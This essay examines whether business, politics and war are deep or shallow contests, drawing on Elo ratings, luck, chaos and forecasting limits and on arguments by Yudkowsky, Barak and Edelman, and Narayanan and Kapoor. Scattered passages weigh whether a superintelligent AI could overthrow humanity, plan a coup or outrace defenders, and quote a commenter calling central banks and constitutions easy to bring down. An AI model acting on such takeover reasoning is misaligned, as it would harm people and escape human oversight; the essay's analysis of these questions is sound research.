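# Whether real-world strategic competition is a deep or a shallow game

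## What makes a contest deep or shallow

The depth of a contest is the number of distinct levels of skill at which competitors can play it. Noughts and crosses has very few, because a child can learn in an afternoon never to lose, and nobody can play better than that. Chess has many, and a player with decades of practice still meets people who beat him easily. The idea also applies to business, politics and war, where depth depends on how far skill at planning, judging and persuading can improve a competitor's chances. A company, government or machine that thought far better than any person might win far more often than its rivals, or its advantage might soon be limited by luck, missing information and the resources other people control.

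The question arises from chess, where programs now beat the best humans even after giving away material. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a fast match 14–2 to the program Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. At a slower pace, however, a thread by Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, shows a grandmaster leading 4–3 with one game left. Some people expect that a far more capable planner could overcome a similar disadvantage outside chess. Others think that business, politics and war give a clever player too few opportunities to use that skill. To judge between these views, we need to know what a level of skill is and how to count levels.

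### Counting levels of skill

Chess federations rank players with the Elo system, and most attempts to count levels start from it. Each player has a rating. The gap between two ratings, D, determines the score that the stronger player can expect, if a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

Under the Elo rating system, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.64 (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020, *Measuring skill and chance in games*), and a 200-point lead raises it to 0.76. In a game without draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention. Adding the same amount to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings.

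A *skill chain* is a series of players in which each beats the one below at a fixed rate. If the steps are 200 rating points, that rate is about three contests in four. Each step multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so a player is favored 10 to 1 over someone two steps below and more than 300 to 1 over someone five steps below. A contest's depth is the length of this chain from a beginner to the best possible play. *Headroom* is the part of the chain above the best humans.

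Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, trace the idea to William Robertie, a world backgammon champion. In 1980 he counted the steps between the best and worst players of a game, where the better player at each step wins 70 to 75% of the time. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, defined the step as a 60% chance of winning and collected estimates for several games: at least 40 levels for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker. The order is believable, but the numbers are rough, partly because some come from Robertie, whose steps were larger. For small-board Go, for instance, Cauwet and colleagues estimate a gap of about 2,200 Elo points between a program that moves at random and the best program. That gap holds 31 steps at 60% but fewer than 12 at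 75%, and their list gives 14.

A long chain of winners and losers can also arise without strategic thinking. Cauwet and colleagues point out that "who was born first" and "who has the largest bank account number" are very deep contests by this measure, since the higher-ranked entrant always wins. Wealth could produce the same pattern in business. If the richer firm always beat the poorer one, the chain would be long, but clever planning would not help a firm win. A stable hierarchy is therefore weak evidence of strategic depth until someone has shown what causes it.

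The chain also works only if all players can be ranked on one ladder. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) describes games as a mixture of a ladder and rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On its account, the cycles fade as players improve, so results at the top depend mostly on skill and less on style. Even where a ladder exists, the Elo formula fits large gaps badly. Cauwet and colleagues added up the small gaps between neighbouring players and got a different total from the one implied by the strongest player's results against the weakest. For this reason alone, extrapolating from small gaps among humans to the win rate of a vastly better player is likely to produce some error.

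### What luck does to the chain

Luck, or noise, is the variation in results that no competitor's choices explain. Suppose a coin flip settles half of all contests and skill settles the rest. A player with a 200-point lead wins 76% of the contests of skill and 50% of the coin flips, or 63% overall. A player of unlimited strength wins every contest of skill but still only half of the coin flips, so no player can win more than 75% overall. Jerdee and Newman give the general rule that if luck alone settles a share α of contests, the highest possible win rate is 1 − α/2.

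| Lead in Elo points | Wins, skill only | Wins, half coin flips | Wins the majority of nine, half coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 76% | 63% | 79% |
| 400 | 91% | 70% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.8% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% | 95% |

If one step of skill means winning three contests in four, the half-luck game is at most one step deep, however much its players know. Repeating the contest restores much of the advantage lost to luck. A player who wins 75% of single contests wins the majority of nine about 95% of the time, and a player with a modest 200-point lead does so 79% of the time. Without the coin flips, a 200-point lead wins the majority of nine games about 96% of the time, the same rate at which a lead of roughly 545 points wins a single game.

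A forum essay, *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, uses this to object to the whole measure. It describes "deca-chess", in which two people play ten games of chess and whoever wins more takes the match, and "coin-chess", in which a three-sided coin decides whether one player wins, the other wins, or they play chess. Both require exactly the same knowledge as chess, yet the skill chain is longer for deca-chess than for chess and shorter for coin-chess. The essay proposes counting in a different unit, the distance between a player's half-hearted play and the same player's best effort, with enough rounds to rule out luck.

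The objection is sound if the question is how much there is to learn in a game, but luck and repetition should count when asking how much a superior competitor would gain. A presidential candidate gets one or two contests in a lifetime, while a trading firm can place thousands of bets in a day, so a thin edge (a small expected advantage per decision) is worth far more to the firm.

Duersch and colleagues took about 4.25 million tournament chess games, replaced a random half of the results with coin flips, and fitted the ratings again. Among regular players, the standard deviation of ratings fell from 171.7 points to 44.9. For two-player online poker it was 22.9, about the same as for chess when coin flips replace three in four results. A poker player one standard deviation better than his opponent wins only 53.3% of their matches, and needs about 105 matches, compared with 3 in chess, to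 have a 75% chance of winning more than half.

People still make a living at online poker. Duersch and colleagues explain this by pointing out that professionals play for many hours, at several tables at once, and choose their opponents. Poker players look for the weakest opponent they can find, while chess players mostly meet people of similar strength. So a game can be very shallow in any single match and still support a profession, if skilled players can easily repeat it and choose whom they play.

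### Separating skill from luck in a record of results

In practice nobody knows in advance what share of a contest luck decides. Statisticians estimate it from results, with an identity that holds for any group of competitors who have each had the same number of trials:

observed variance of average results = variance of skill + (variance of luck)/(number of trials)

Playing more rounds makes a golfer's average score depend more on skill and less on luck. *Luck and Skill in Tournament Golf* (2018), published in the magazine *Chance*, models a player's score in one round as the sum of the course's difficulty that day, the player's skill, and luck. Skill stays the same from round to round, while luck is different each time and partly cancels out. Over a tournament's four rounds, the variance in a player's average score due to luck falls to a quarter of its one-round value, while the variance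 due to skill is unchanged.

*Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) applies the same reasoning to baseball. The result of one evenly balanced game, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.25, so luck contributes 0.25/g to the variance of a team's winning percentage after g games. Teams differ in talent with a standard deviation of 0.058, so luck and talent contribute equally after about 74 games. By these figures, talent explains about 1% of the variance after one game, 12% after ten, and a little over two thirds after a full season of 162.

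These numbers weaken most arguments based on famous careers. If political leaders differed in electoral skill as much as baseball teams differ in talent, and each fought three elections, luck would account for about 96% of the variance in their records. The identity also requires that skill stay constant and that luck be independent of skill and of luck in other trials. Sport roughly meets these conditions, but public life often doesn't. A firm that wins once has more money for the next contest, and a single recession can spoil ten decisions at once.

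### Three quantities under one word

In arguments about the real world, "depth" can mean how much skill varies among people now, how much better than the best of them a player could be, or how much of what is at stake depends on skill. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings without noticing.

The spread in ability among competitors does not measure a contest's headroom, the room it leaves for better play. Jerdee and Newman fitted a model with separate terms for luck and depth to fifteen sets of win-loss data. They measured depth as the number of steps between a typical pair of competitors, where a competitor one step ahead has a 73% chance of winning. Depth was 1.17 steps for online chess, 1.73 for international men's football, 4.25 for the hierarchy in which American computer science departments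 hire one another's doctoral graduates, and over 100 for dominance among captive hyenas. The hyenas' high figure does not mean that their contests leave more room for thought than chess. Jerdee and Newman explain that the figure depends on who competes as well as on the game. Sports and games tend to pair evenly matched opponents because lopsided matches are dull, but hyenas' contests are not restricted in this way.

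A tournament for grandmasters alone would look even shallower because the players are close in skill, yet chess programs play far better than all of them. Similarly, a finding that chief executives or generals differ little in ability would leave open how much better than them it is possible to be. A wide spread in skill can also make a shallow game look deep. In a class of seven-year-olds, some know how to draw at noughts and crosses and some do not, so the spread is wide even though the best child already plays perfectly.

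Close results are also ambiguous. Jerdee and Newman found that in competitions where most matches are even, a shallow game and one governed by luck fit the record about equally well. If rival firms or parties trade victories, the record of wins cannot show whether they are equally good at something that rewards skill or are winning by chance.

The share of the stakes that depends on skill is also a separate matter, as the half-luck game shows. A player 1,000 points above an opponent already wins 74.8% of the time, and unlimited further skill would add only about 0.2 of a percentage point. That player has practically reached the *skill ceiling*, the level beyond which more skill no longer improves results. Against an equal, unlimited further skill would raise the win rate from 50% to 75%. Headroom is therefore worth most against the strongest opponents and hardly anything against those a player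 already outclasses.

The stakes of a contest matter as much as the win rate. An extra 25 percentage points of win probability in a struggle for control of a country may be worth more than certain victory in a thousand games of chess. Much of what people care about may also depend on harvests, epidemics or the age of the population, whoever wins. Someone can therefore consistently believe that political skill has enormous room to improve but affects few of the things that matter, or that it has little room to improve but the stakes are so high that a, small improvement would be decisive.

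### Depth as room for problem-solving

Win rates measure depth by its effect on results. In *Depth in Strategic Games*, the game designer Frank Lantz and four co-authors (2017) look for the property of a game's rules that produces this effect. They treat depth as a game's capacity to absorb sustained problem-solving. People can keep improving at a deep game for a lifetime. Snakes and ladders absorbs no problem-solving because the players make no choices.

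Lantz and colleagues plot the strength of a strategy against the effort it demands. Effort is measured by the number of operations, the working memory, and the length of the shortest complete description of the strategy. Strength is measured by win rate or quality of moves, with perfect play as the maximum. A deep game has a "strategy ladder", a ranked sequence of approximate solutions in which somewhat more effort keeps giving a somewhat better result. In a shallow game, the best available strategy is simple. It may be a single trick, or it may be pure search, where a player can only enumerate the possibilities and no general insight shortens the work. Deep games fall between order and disorder because they have enough structure for rules of thumb to replace search, but too much variety for any one rule to be enough.

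Difficulty differs from depth. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021), which uses the strategy ladder to judge reconstructions of old board games, finds a game uninteresting if its winning strategy is too easy to learn, and also if its strategies are too hard to learn. Business, politics and war are plainly hard but not necessarily deep, because a situation can be so disordered that a great deal of extra thought brings no advantage.

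Researchers disagree about whether depth is a property of the game alone. Lantz and colleagues want a measure that does not depend on the players' psychology. In *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues reply that a game may be deep for one player or program and shallow for another, so nobody can call one game deeper than another without saying who is playing. They have a point, and it matters for headroom. The curve for some real contest might stay flat across the whole range of human effort, then start to rise at strategies too long for any human to hold in mind. Or it might rise through the human range and stop rising just above it. Observing people can show only the human part of the curve, so claims about the rest need a separate argument.

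### Why the real world has no rating list

Statesmen are hard to rate on an Elo scale because ratings require many games under comparable conditions. *Game Arena* (2026), an evaluation of language models at chess, poker and the hidden-role party game Werewolf, had every pair of models play under identical conditions and fixed the chess scale by setting the weakest model to zero. Werewolf was harder to rate because its teams are unequal and its roles differ in power, so a raw win rate mixes a player's skill with the luck of the role. The evaluation used about 31,000 games to separate the two.

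The contests must also link the players to one another. Duersch and colleagues dropped players whose games did not connect them to the rest of the data, and counted someone as a regular only after 25 matches. Jerdee and Newman explain that the most common way of fitting ratings fails unless a chain of victories leads from every player to every other. Better statistical methods can produce ratings without such a chain, but those ratings depend heavily on the statistician's prior assumptions.

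Business, politics and war meet almost none of the conditions for measuring depth. Wars begin with unequal armies on unequal ground, much as Werewolf players are dealt unequal roles by chance. Few commanders or party leaders fight 25 comparable contests, and defeat often removes the loser before anyone can observe a second try. No series of results links a general of 1810 to one of 2010, or a supermarket chain to a shipping line. Results are seldom a clear win or loss, and people still argue over who gained from a treaty a century after it was signed. Chess players can use a much stronger program to check how far their moves fell short of good play. Nobody has a comparable way to assess a merger or a campaign, so we have to infer the depth of these contests from indirect signs, such as whether past winners keep winning.

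## The case that real-world competition is deep

The real world has no rating list like the one in chess, so people who believe it is a deep game argue from how it works. A company or an army can try anything that physics and its budget allow, while a chess player is limited to fixed pieces and legal moves. People also seem to play the real game badly, and a competitor that could act faster than its rivals, and in more places, would not have to take turns with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, is the best-known advocate of this view and the source of much of its vocabulary.

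### Moves that rivals have never considered

In *Rich domain*, Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search out all the best strategies. It must also be hard for us to prove, from the rules we know, that some event cannot happen or some goal is out of reach. His examples run from noughts and crosses as pure logic, through chess and Go, to noughts and crosses in the real world, then the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above Go because its players sit in a room, where one of them could distract the other, bribe the referee or add a cross while nobody is looking.

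Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable within the game for a novice, though the novice knows it will not knock over the table. Often an agent is uncontainable because it is smarter than we are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play chess at least as well as it could.

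Competition could also be deep in a stronger sense, if one competitor knows facts that the others don't. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century householder who wants a cooler house. He would understand running river water over the walls, but he could study a sketch of an air conditioner and still not see that it would work, because he doesn't know the physics behind it. Chess has no equivalent, since both players know every legal move. If business, politics and war are like the householder's problem, a rival with better knowledge could win by methods that nobody else would think to guard against.

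However, a game with a vast number of options can still be shallow. Suppose two players each write down a hundred-digit number and the higher one wins. Each has about 10^100 options, but the best is obviously a row of nines. Or suppose each secretly picks a whole number from one to a million, and one player wins if the sum is odd, the other if it is even. Anyone who picks at random wins exactly half the time against any opponent. Irregularity may even count against depth, because Lantz and colleagues place deep games between order and disorder, where rules of thumb still work.

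Yudkowsky's second condition concerns what we can prove, and failing to prove a limit doesn't show that there isn't one. *Rich domain* is advice for designers of safe AI systems, who have to assume that a smarter opponent will find the smallest loophole in their reasoning. That assumption is sensible for their work, but it doesn't estimate how often such loopholes exist. Yudkowsky also grants that a program may keep surprising us while being less competent overall, because it searches an unfamiliar part of the possibilities. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be read this way.

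Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case more recently in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't claim that intelligence always brings power, and in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they deny that these limits must fall close to the human range, and point out that humans far outstrip chimpanzees and have been to the moon.

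The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is the strongest evidence in this group of arguments. A chimpanzee that looked only at other chimpanzees could not have known how much more capable another species could be. But individual intelligence explains only part of the gap. The moon landing took many thousands of people and several centuries of accumulated physics, and one human raised among chimpanzees would not have achieved much. The gap between chimpanzees and humans also doesn't show that an equally large advance beyond humans is possible. According to a Lawfare review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

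Chess shows why it can be a mistake to declare too early a limit on what skill can overcome. In the forum post *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 describes playing Stockfish 14, a program rated around 3549, with its queen removed at the start of each game. The amateur lost only one game in ten and concluded that a large enough resource advantage will always beat intelligence. Commenters objected that Stockfish assumes a perfect opponent, so it sets no traps for a weak one. Another program, LeelaQueenOdds, trained against a model of strong human players and learned to expect their mistakes. According to a comment under the same post, Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that a human needed a fast-chess rating of about 2550 on the website Lichess to break even against Leela without its queen, and about 3050 if it lacked only a rook.

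So the amateur had found the limit of one way of playing, and a program with the same handicap and rules went far beyond it. This supports the deep view, though perhaps less than it seems to. Leela won by predicting its opponents' errors, which required a very large record of how people play chess, and not by inventing a new kind of move. The handicap also still mattered, since the missing queen lets a human who is 500 points weaker compete on roughly even terms.

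### The small child at the chessboard

The boldest estimate of how far play could improve beyond the human level comes from a comment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. The commenter argues that intelligence soon stops helping in noughts and crosses because the game is so small, that it helps for longer in chess because chess is larger, and that the physical universe is vastly larger still. The commenter concludes that humans play what they call the game of Real Life like a four-year-old at a third game of chess who keeps forgetting half the rules. As evidence, the commenter cites the poor decisions people make every day and the Chinese government's inability, at the time, to match OpenAI's language models despite having far more money.

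Taken literally, this puts the best statesmen and executives near the bottom of the skill chain. The hundred-digit game already shows that a large game need not be deep, so the comparison depends on its evidence. The example of China is weak because, as another commenter replied, China had not put all its money into language models, and a government that has not done something may still be able to do it.

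In a longer reply, one commenter disputes the comparison with chess. People in the real world act under great uncertainty, the commenter argues, and small changes in an action usually make small changes in the result. Most good plans are similar to many others that would work about as well, so finding the very best one gains little, whereas in chess a piece on the wrong square can lose the game. Uncertainty also means that greater intelligence helps on average, over a long time, but may not matter in a single struggle. The commenter's example is a contest to predict the weather a year ahead, in which a genius would do hardly better than anyone else. A defender of the small-child view answered that the genius would still be much better at predicting the weather in two days. That is true, and it helps a player who can act every two days, but it is little use to someone who must commit to a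 plan now and learn the result in a year.

The original comment concedes that we usually notice the daily blunders only in hindsight. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easily they could have foreseen it (hindsight bias). A failed merger looks foolish afterwards, and a successful one might have too if it had failed. To show that people play badly, a critic would have to record judgments in advance, including those that later prove wrong, and compare them with the decisions of the people in charge.

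Yudkowsky did commit himself early in one well-known case. *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), describes his judgment that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank later changed course under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, and the book presents what followed as confirmation. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) counters that Japan's economy did not do especially well after the change and that policy never became loose enough to produce inflation. Yudkowsky had himself called the example cherry-picked. Even if he was right about Japan, we can learn little from one success without a count of the times that he, or any other confident outsider, was wrong.

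### Speed and many fronts

Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a million times faster than its opponent must still wait for the reply. Real life is continuous, so, as a comment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out, a much faster competitor could make a thousand moves for each one its rival makes.

This advantage is larger when more of the time goes into thinking. If a company spends a fifth of a project deciding what to do and the rest waiting for suppliers, customers and courts, instant decisions would shorten the project by only 20%. If deciding takes nine tenths of the time, they would shorten it by 90%. Faster thinking therefore helps a great deal in trading or in breaking into computers, and much less in building a railway.

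The number of fronts also matters. A player who needs only one success from fifty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance, will get it 92% of the time. This suits a burglar or an investor in new companies. But a plan that needs fifty steps to go right, each with a 95% chance, succeeds only 8% of the time. Acting on many fronts therefore favours players looking for one way in over those with elaborate plans. The 92% figure applies only if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason and the first failure doesn't alert the other side.

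Rivals do respond, but the commenters disagree about how well. One examined the American central bank and constitution as a security engineer would, and found them badly designed and probably easy to bring down. This commenter argued that civilisation survives because no inhuman opponent has yet tried to destroy it, and cited Operation Bernhard, Germany's wartime forgery of British banknotes, which supposedly came close to wrecking the currency. Another replied that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier fortunes and then issued a safer note, since people can rewrite a society's rules when they need to. A third doubted that the historical record supported the Bernhard story.

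Defenders can also invent moves outside the known rules, and they usually outnumber the attacker, which is a good reply to the argument from open-ended options. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues similarly that other people's reactions would force even a superintelligent planner into a game with many players and deep uncertainty, rather than a problem it could solve alone. A fast attacker would have its best chance if it finished before anyone could change the rules.

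### Mistakes that nobody can exploit

Even if people play badly, a competitor gains from their mistakes only if it can act on them, and *Inadequate Equilibria* explains when this is possible. Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate if it leaves obvious, cheap improvements undone, and exploitable if someone can profit from what it gets wrong. Many systems are inadequate without being exploitable.

He asks the reader to imagine a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are sure that prices can only rise. The buyers bid until half of them give up. Ten thousand professional investors can see that prices will fall, but they can't borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later for less, as they could with a share, so they can only stay away. If a house were clearly too cheap, many of them would try to buy it at once. Foolish buyers can therefore easily lose money in this market, but even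 clever ones will find it hard to make any. In this market, the skill chain has a large step from foolish to competent buyers and hardly any steps above that.

Some opportunities have almost no *capacity*, meaning they can absorb very little money or effort before they disappear. During the 2016 American presidential election, prices on the betting site PredictIt implied that Hillary Clinton had a 60% chance of winning, while prices on the larger site Betfair implied 80%. Yudkowsky looked into buying the cheaper bets and found that fees, taxes and an $850 limit would leave him an expected gain of about $30. Without those obstacles, he argues, other people would already have bought until the two prices agreed.

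Institutional mistakes can persist for a similar reason. In Yudkowsky's simplified model of science, researchers want citations and the people who fund them want prestige, so a cheap project that would save many lives but bring neither doesn't get done. If the funders cared about saving lives, one altruistic researcher could get the project funded. When both sides have the wrong aim, a lone altruist on either side can't find a partner. In *Living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter, Yudkowsky says he has watched people attack problems of this kind and fail, usually because they supposed they could win by doing better at the thing they cared about, when the people inside the system were already competing as hard as they could for something else. He calls this mistake the Free Energy Fallacy.

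A badly run world may still offer little room for a better player to gain an advantage, because a contest rewards only some kinds of better play. For example, an economist who correctly spots a trillion-dollar error at a central bank still can't set the bank's policy. A long list of human failures is therefore weak evidence that competition is deep until someone shows how a competitor could turn each failure into money, votes or territory.

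Believers in depth can reasonably answer that whether a system is exploitable depends on who is trying. Yudkowsky notes that when economists call a market efficient, they mean relative to today's investors, and that a superintelligence might predict price movements that no fund manager can. A lone researcher can't fix a system that is broken in two places, but an organisation that could both fund the work and carry it out would need nobody's agreement. But such an organisation's advantage over the researcher is mostly money, and Yudkowsky says that individuals who are not billionaires can seldom fix grossly inadequate systems. A clever newcomer would first have to become rich or powerful by exploiting smaller mistakes, which would work only if small advantages compound faster than bad luck and rivals can take them away.

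## The case that real-world competition is shallow

One can expect machines to become far more capable than people and still think that this ability would help them little in strategic competition. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific research. But they doubt that it would gain much from planning years ahead, because the results of such plans soon become unpredictable for everyone. Other sceptics argue that people already forecast and persuade almost as well as is possible, or that people may have missed few opportunities.

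### How foresight runs out

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the *horizon*, the time between a decision and the result used to judge it. At a short horizon, more data and better analysis make a forecast much more accurate. Every forecaster's error grows with the horizon, because small unknowns have time to produce large effects. Eventually the best forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule, such as expecting next July to be like an average July. Beyond that point, extra ability helps very little, since anyone can follow the rule.

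Large simulations of the atmosphere forecast the weather well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the same place, according to Heninger and Johnson (2023) in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. Barak and Edelman also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb nearly settles and questions on which even elaborate models do no better than chance, because effort helps most on the questions in between.

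In chaotic systems, small uncertainties grow so fast that much more precise measurements extend predictions only slightly. Pinball is an example. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. A player who measured the ball's position a thousand times more precisely than a rival could predict only about four more bounces, since 5^4 is 625.

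A simplified market shows the same effect over years. Suppose that demand each year differs from its long-run average by 80% of the previous year's difference, plus the effect of new events that nobody could foresee. The share of the variation in demand h years ahead that a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the present could explain is

0.8^(2h)

This comes to 64% for next year, 11% for five years ahead and 1% for ten. Perfect knowledge of the present would be useful for setting next year's budget but almost useless for sizing a factory that opens in ten years.

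Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. Other people can test what engineers make before relying on it, whereas nobody can judge a leader's strategy with confidence until the organisation has carried it out. They support this with the cognitive test scores of Swedish leaders. One reader of the essay objects that jobs don't divide so neatly. The reader notes that the mathematician Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Perelman completed the proof, while many chief executives care mostly about the next quarter. This objection weakens the comparison of occupations but not the argument about prediction.

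AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts part of the argument but disputes how far it goes. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself difficult, so the best possible play may still demand great skill at long horizons, even though each further increase in intelligence helps less. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a smaller gap between people and a superior planner, but not one close to zero. In the simplified market, for example, an 11% share at five years is still an advantage, though a small one for a manufacturer that chooses the site of its main factory only once in a generation.

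### An AI chief executive against an AI adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The human-led firm's AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something the human can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human would decide and then check the results.

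An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy that nobody could justify step by step. Similarly, a chess program may give up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. A firm would have to follow such a strategy blindly until it worked. Barak and Edelman expect little benefit from these strategies, because unpredictable events upset long sequences of moves and counter-moves. They also doubt that a sensible board would agree to one. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition about business, but they see no evidence for it in what deep learning has achieved.

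Barak and Edelman also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. A human executive might therefore use an adviser's discoveries without being able to make them. This is plausible for a proof or a piece of software, but less so for a ten-year strategy, which by Barak and Edelman's own definition nobody can assess with confidence in advance. If the adviser misjudged how rivals would react, the executive might not notice until it was too late.

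The contest between the two firms is also a poor test of depth. Two chess players who consult the same strong program will play about evenly, but that doesn't make chess a shallow game. Similarly, a firm with a human chief executive might keep up because its AI advisers supplied most of the skill. That would matter a lot to anyone worried about machines taking control, but it would not show that skill makes little difference in strategic competition.

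### People may already be near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that chess gives people the wrong idea of how far a machine could outperform them. Computers dominate chess because they calculate much faster than people, but that speed is irrelevant to most real tasks. In the few where it matters, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system.

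Narayanan and Kapoor think that many other tasks have high *irreducible error*, which is the error left in a prediction even when someone uses all available information as well as possible. Suppose the best possible forecaster could call 75% of close elections correctly, because the rest depend on events that nobody could foresee. Even the most intelligent rival could then outperform someone who already calls 72% correctly by at most three percentage points.

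Narayanan and Kapoor think people are close to this limit in two areas. They predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They specify self-interest because tests of AI persuasion often require very little of people, such as agreeing with a claim or giving a £20 bonus to charity.

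Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are not yet precise. People are often badly calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen more or less often than that, and they run out of patience when trying to persuade someone. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much allowance to make for such minor weaknesses, so both sides could claim to be right after a narrow result.

The essay leaves out military AI, because its capabilities are classified and it needs a separate analysis, so the essay's case covers business and politics but not war. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the core of the thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact. The thesis could therefore hold even if the predictions about forecasting and persuasion were both wrong. The case for shallow competition would be weakened more, because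 forecasting and persuasion are a large part of what a strategist does.

Narayanan and Kapoor also insist on comparing AI with people who use tools, including AI. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of knowledge and technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that people with AI win this comparison almost by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves the team. Barak and Edelman note that people working with chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but the 2026 reply estimates that the human had nothing left to contribute by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human partner in chess can now do little better than defer to the machine, and attribute this to the human's lack of speed.

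The reply also cites chess experts' past confidence that computers couldn't beat top players. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch in 1997. This is another warning against declaring limits too early, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about elections as well as programs. The extra speed that helps a computer find better chess moves can't give it information that doesn't exist yet.

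Protein folding is a better counterexample because people seemed to have reached a limit. According to the 2026 reply, human accuracy at predicting protein structure had levelled off at about 40% before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. So when people stop improving, the remaining error may still be reducible. However, a protein's structure depends largely on its chemical sequence, which researchers can already read, while an election may depend on a scandal that hasn't happened. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence about how much political forecasting can improve.

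In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project instead expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that calculations of what it can't do no longer matter. Self-improvement could overcome slow thinking or poor models of the world, but not irreducible error. The two sides would still need to find out how much of the error in human forecasts is irreducible.

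### A room of children's blocks

Even without luck, a contest may be shallow because it offers few possibilities. In a thought experiment from online discussions of AI, the whole universe is a white room with a pile of children's blocks. A mouse can do little there, and a chimpanzee can throw the blocks about and perhaps stack a few. A person can build towers, walls and maybe a crude house. A superintelligent robot could hardly do more, because the person has already found nearly everything that can be done with the blocks.

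Humans gained a great deal from having more dexterous hands than chimpanzees, but a robot with a thousand perfect hands would not rule the world. Intelligence might likewise bring little further advantage beyond the human level.

The thought experiment shows that such a limit is possible, but not that we are near it. Some contests resemble the room. For example, two petrol stations selling the same fuel at the same crossroads can change little except their prices. A whole economy is less confined, because people keep inventing new materials, medicines and ways to organise work. We might also think we have tried everything when we have not, just as someone in the room might before learning to make fire.

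*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* raises the same difficulty for arguments from unpredictability. To show that a superior planner would gain little, a sceptic must show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world that anyone could use. That would also rule out much of the further human progress that most people expect. This is a fair reply to the claim that the whole world is shallow, but Barak and Edelman claim only that ability brings diminishing returns when strategies run over years.

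### Finding one strategy that works

Another comment under Barak and Edelman's essay argues that they put the burden of proof on the wrong side. An AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so sceptics would have to show that no such strategy exists. The comment is right that clever planning can have a low average return and still produce a few enormous successes.

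But the planner must either recognise the successful strategy beforehand or be able to try many. Suppose one plan in a thousand would work. If nobody can tell which, a genius who picks one has the same 0.1% chance as a fool. If the genius can narrow the list to twenty, the chance rises to 5%. That is fifty times better, but still poor odds for someone planning a coup, who is unlikely to get a second attempt.

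### Steering without long forecasts

A planner may not need to see far ahead if it can keep correcting its course. A sailor racing towards a buoy directly upwind has to zigzag, and nobody could forecast every change in the wind's strength and direction before the start. The sailor still reaches the buoy by watching the wind and adjusting course each time it shifts.

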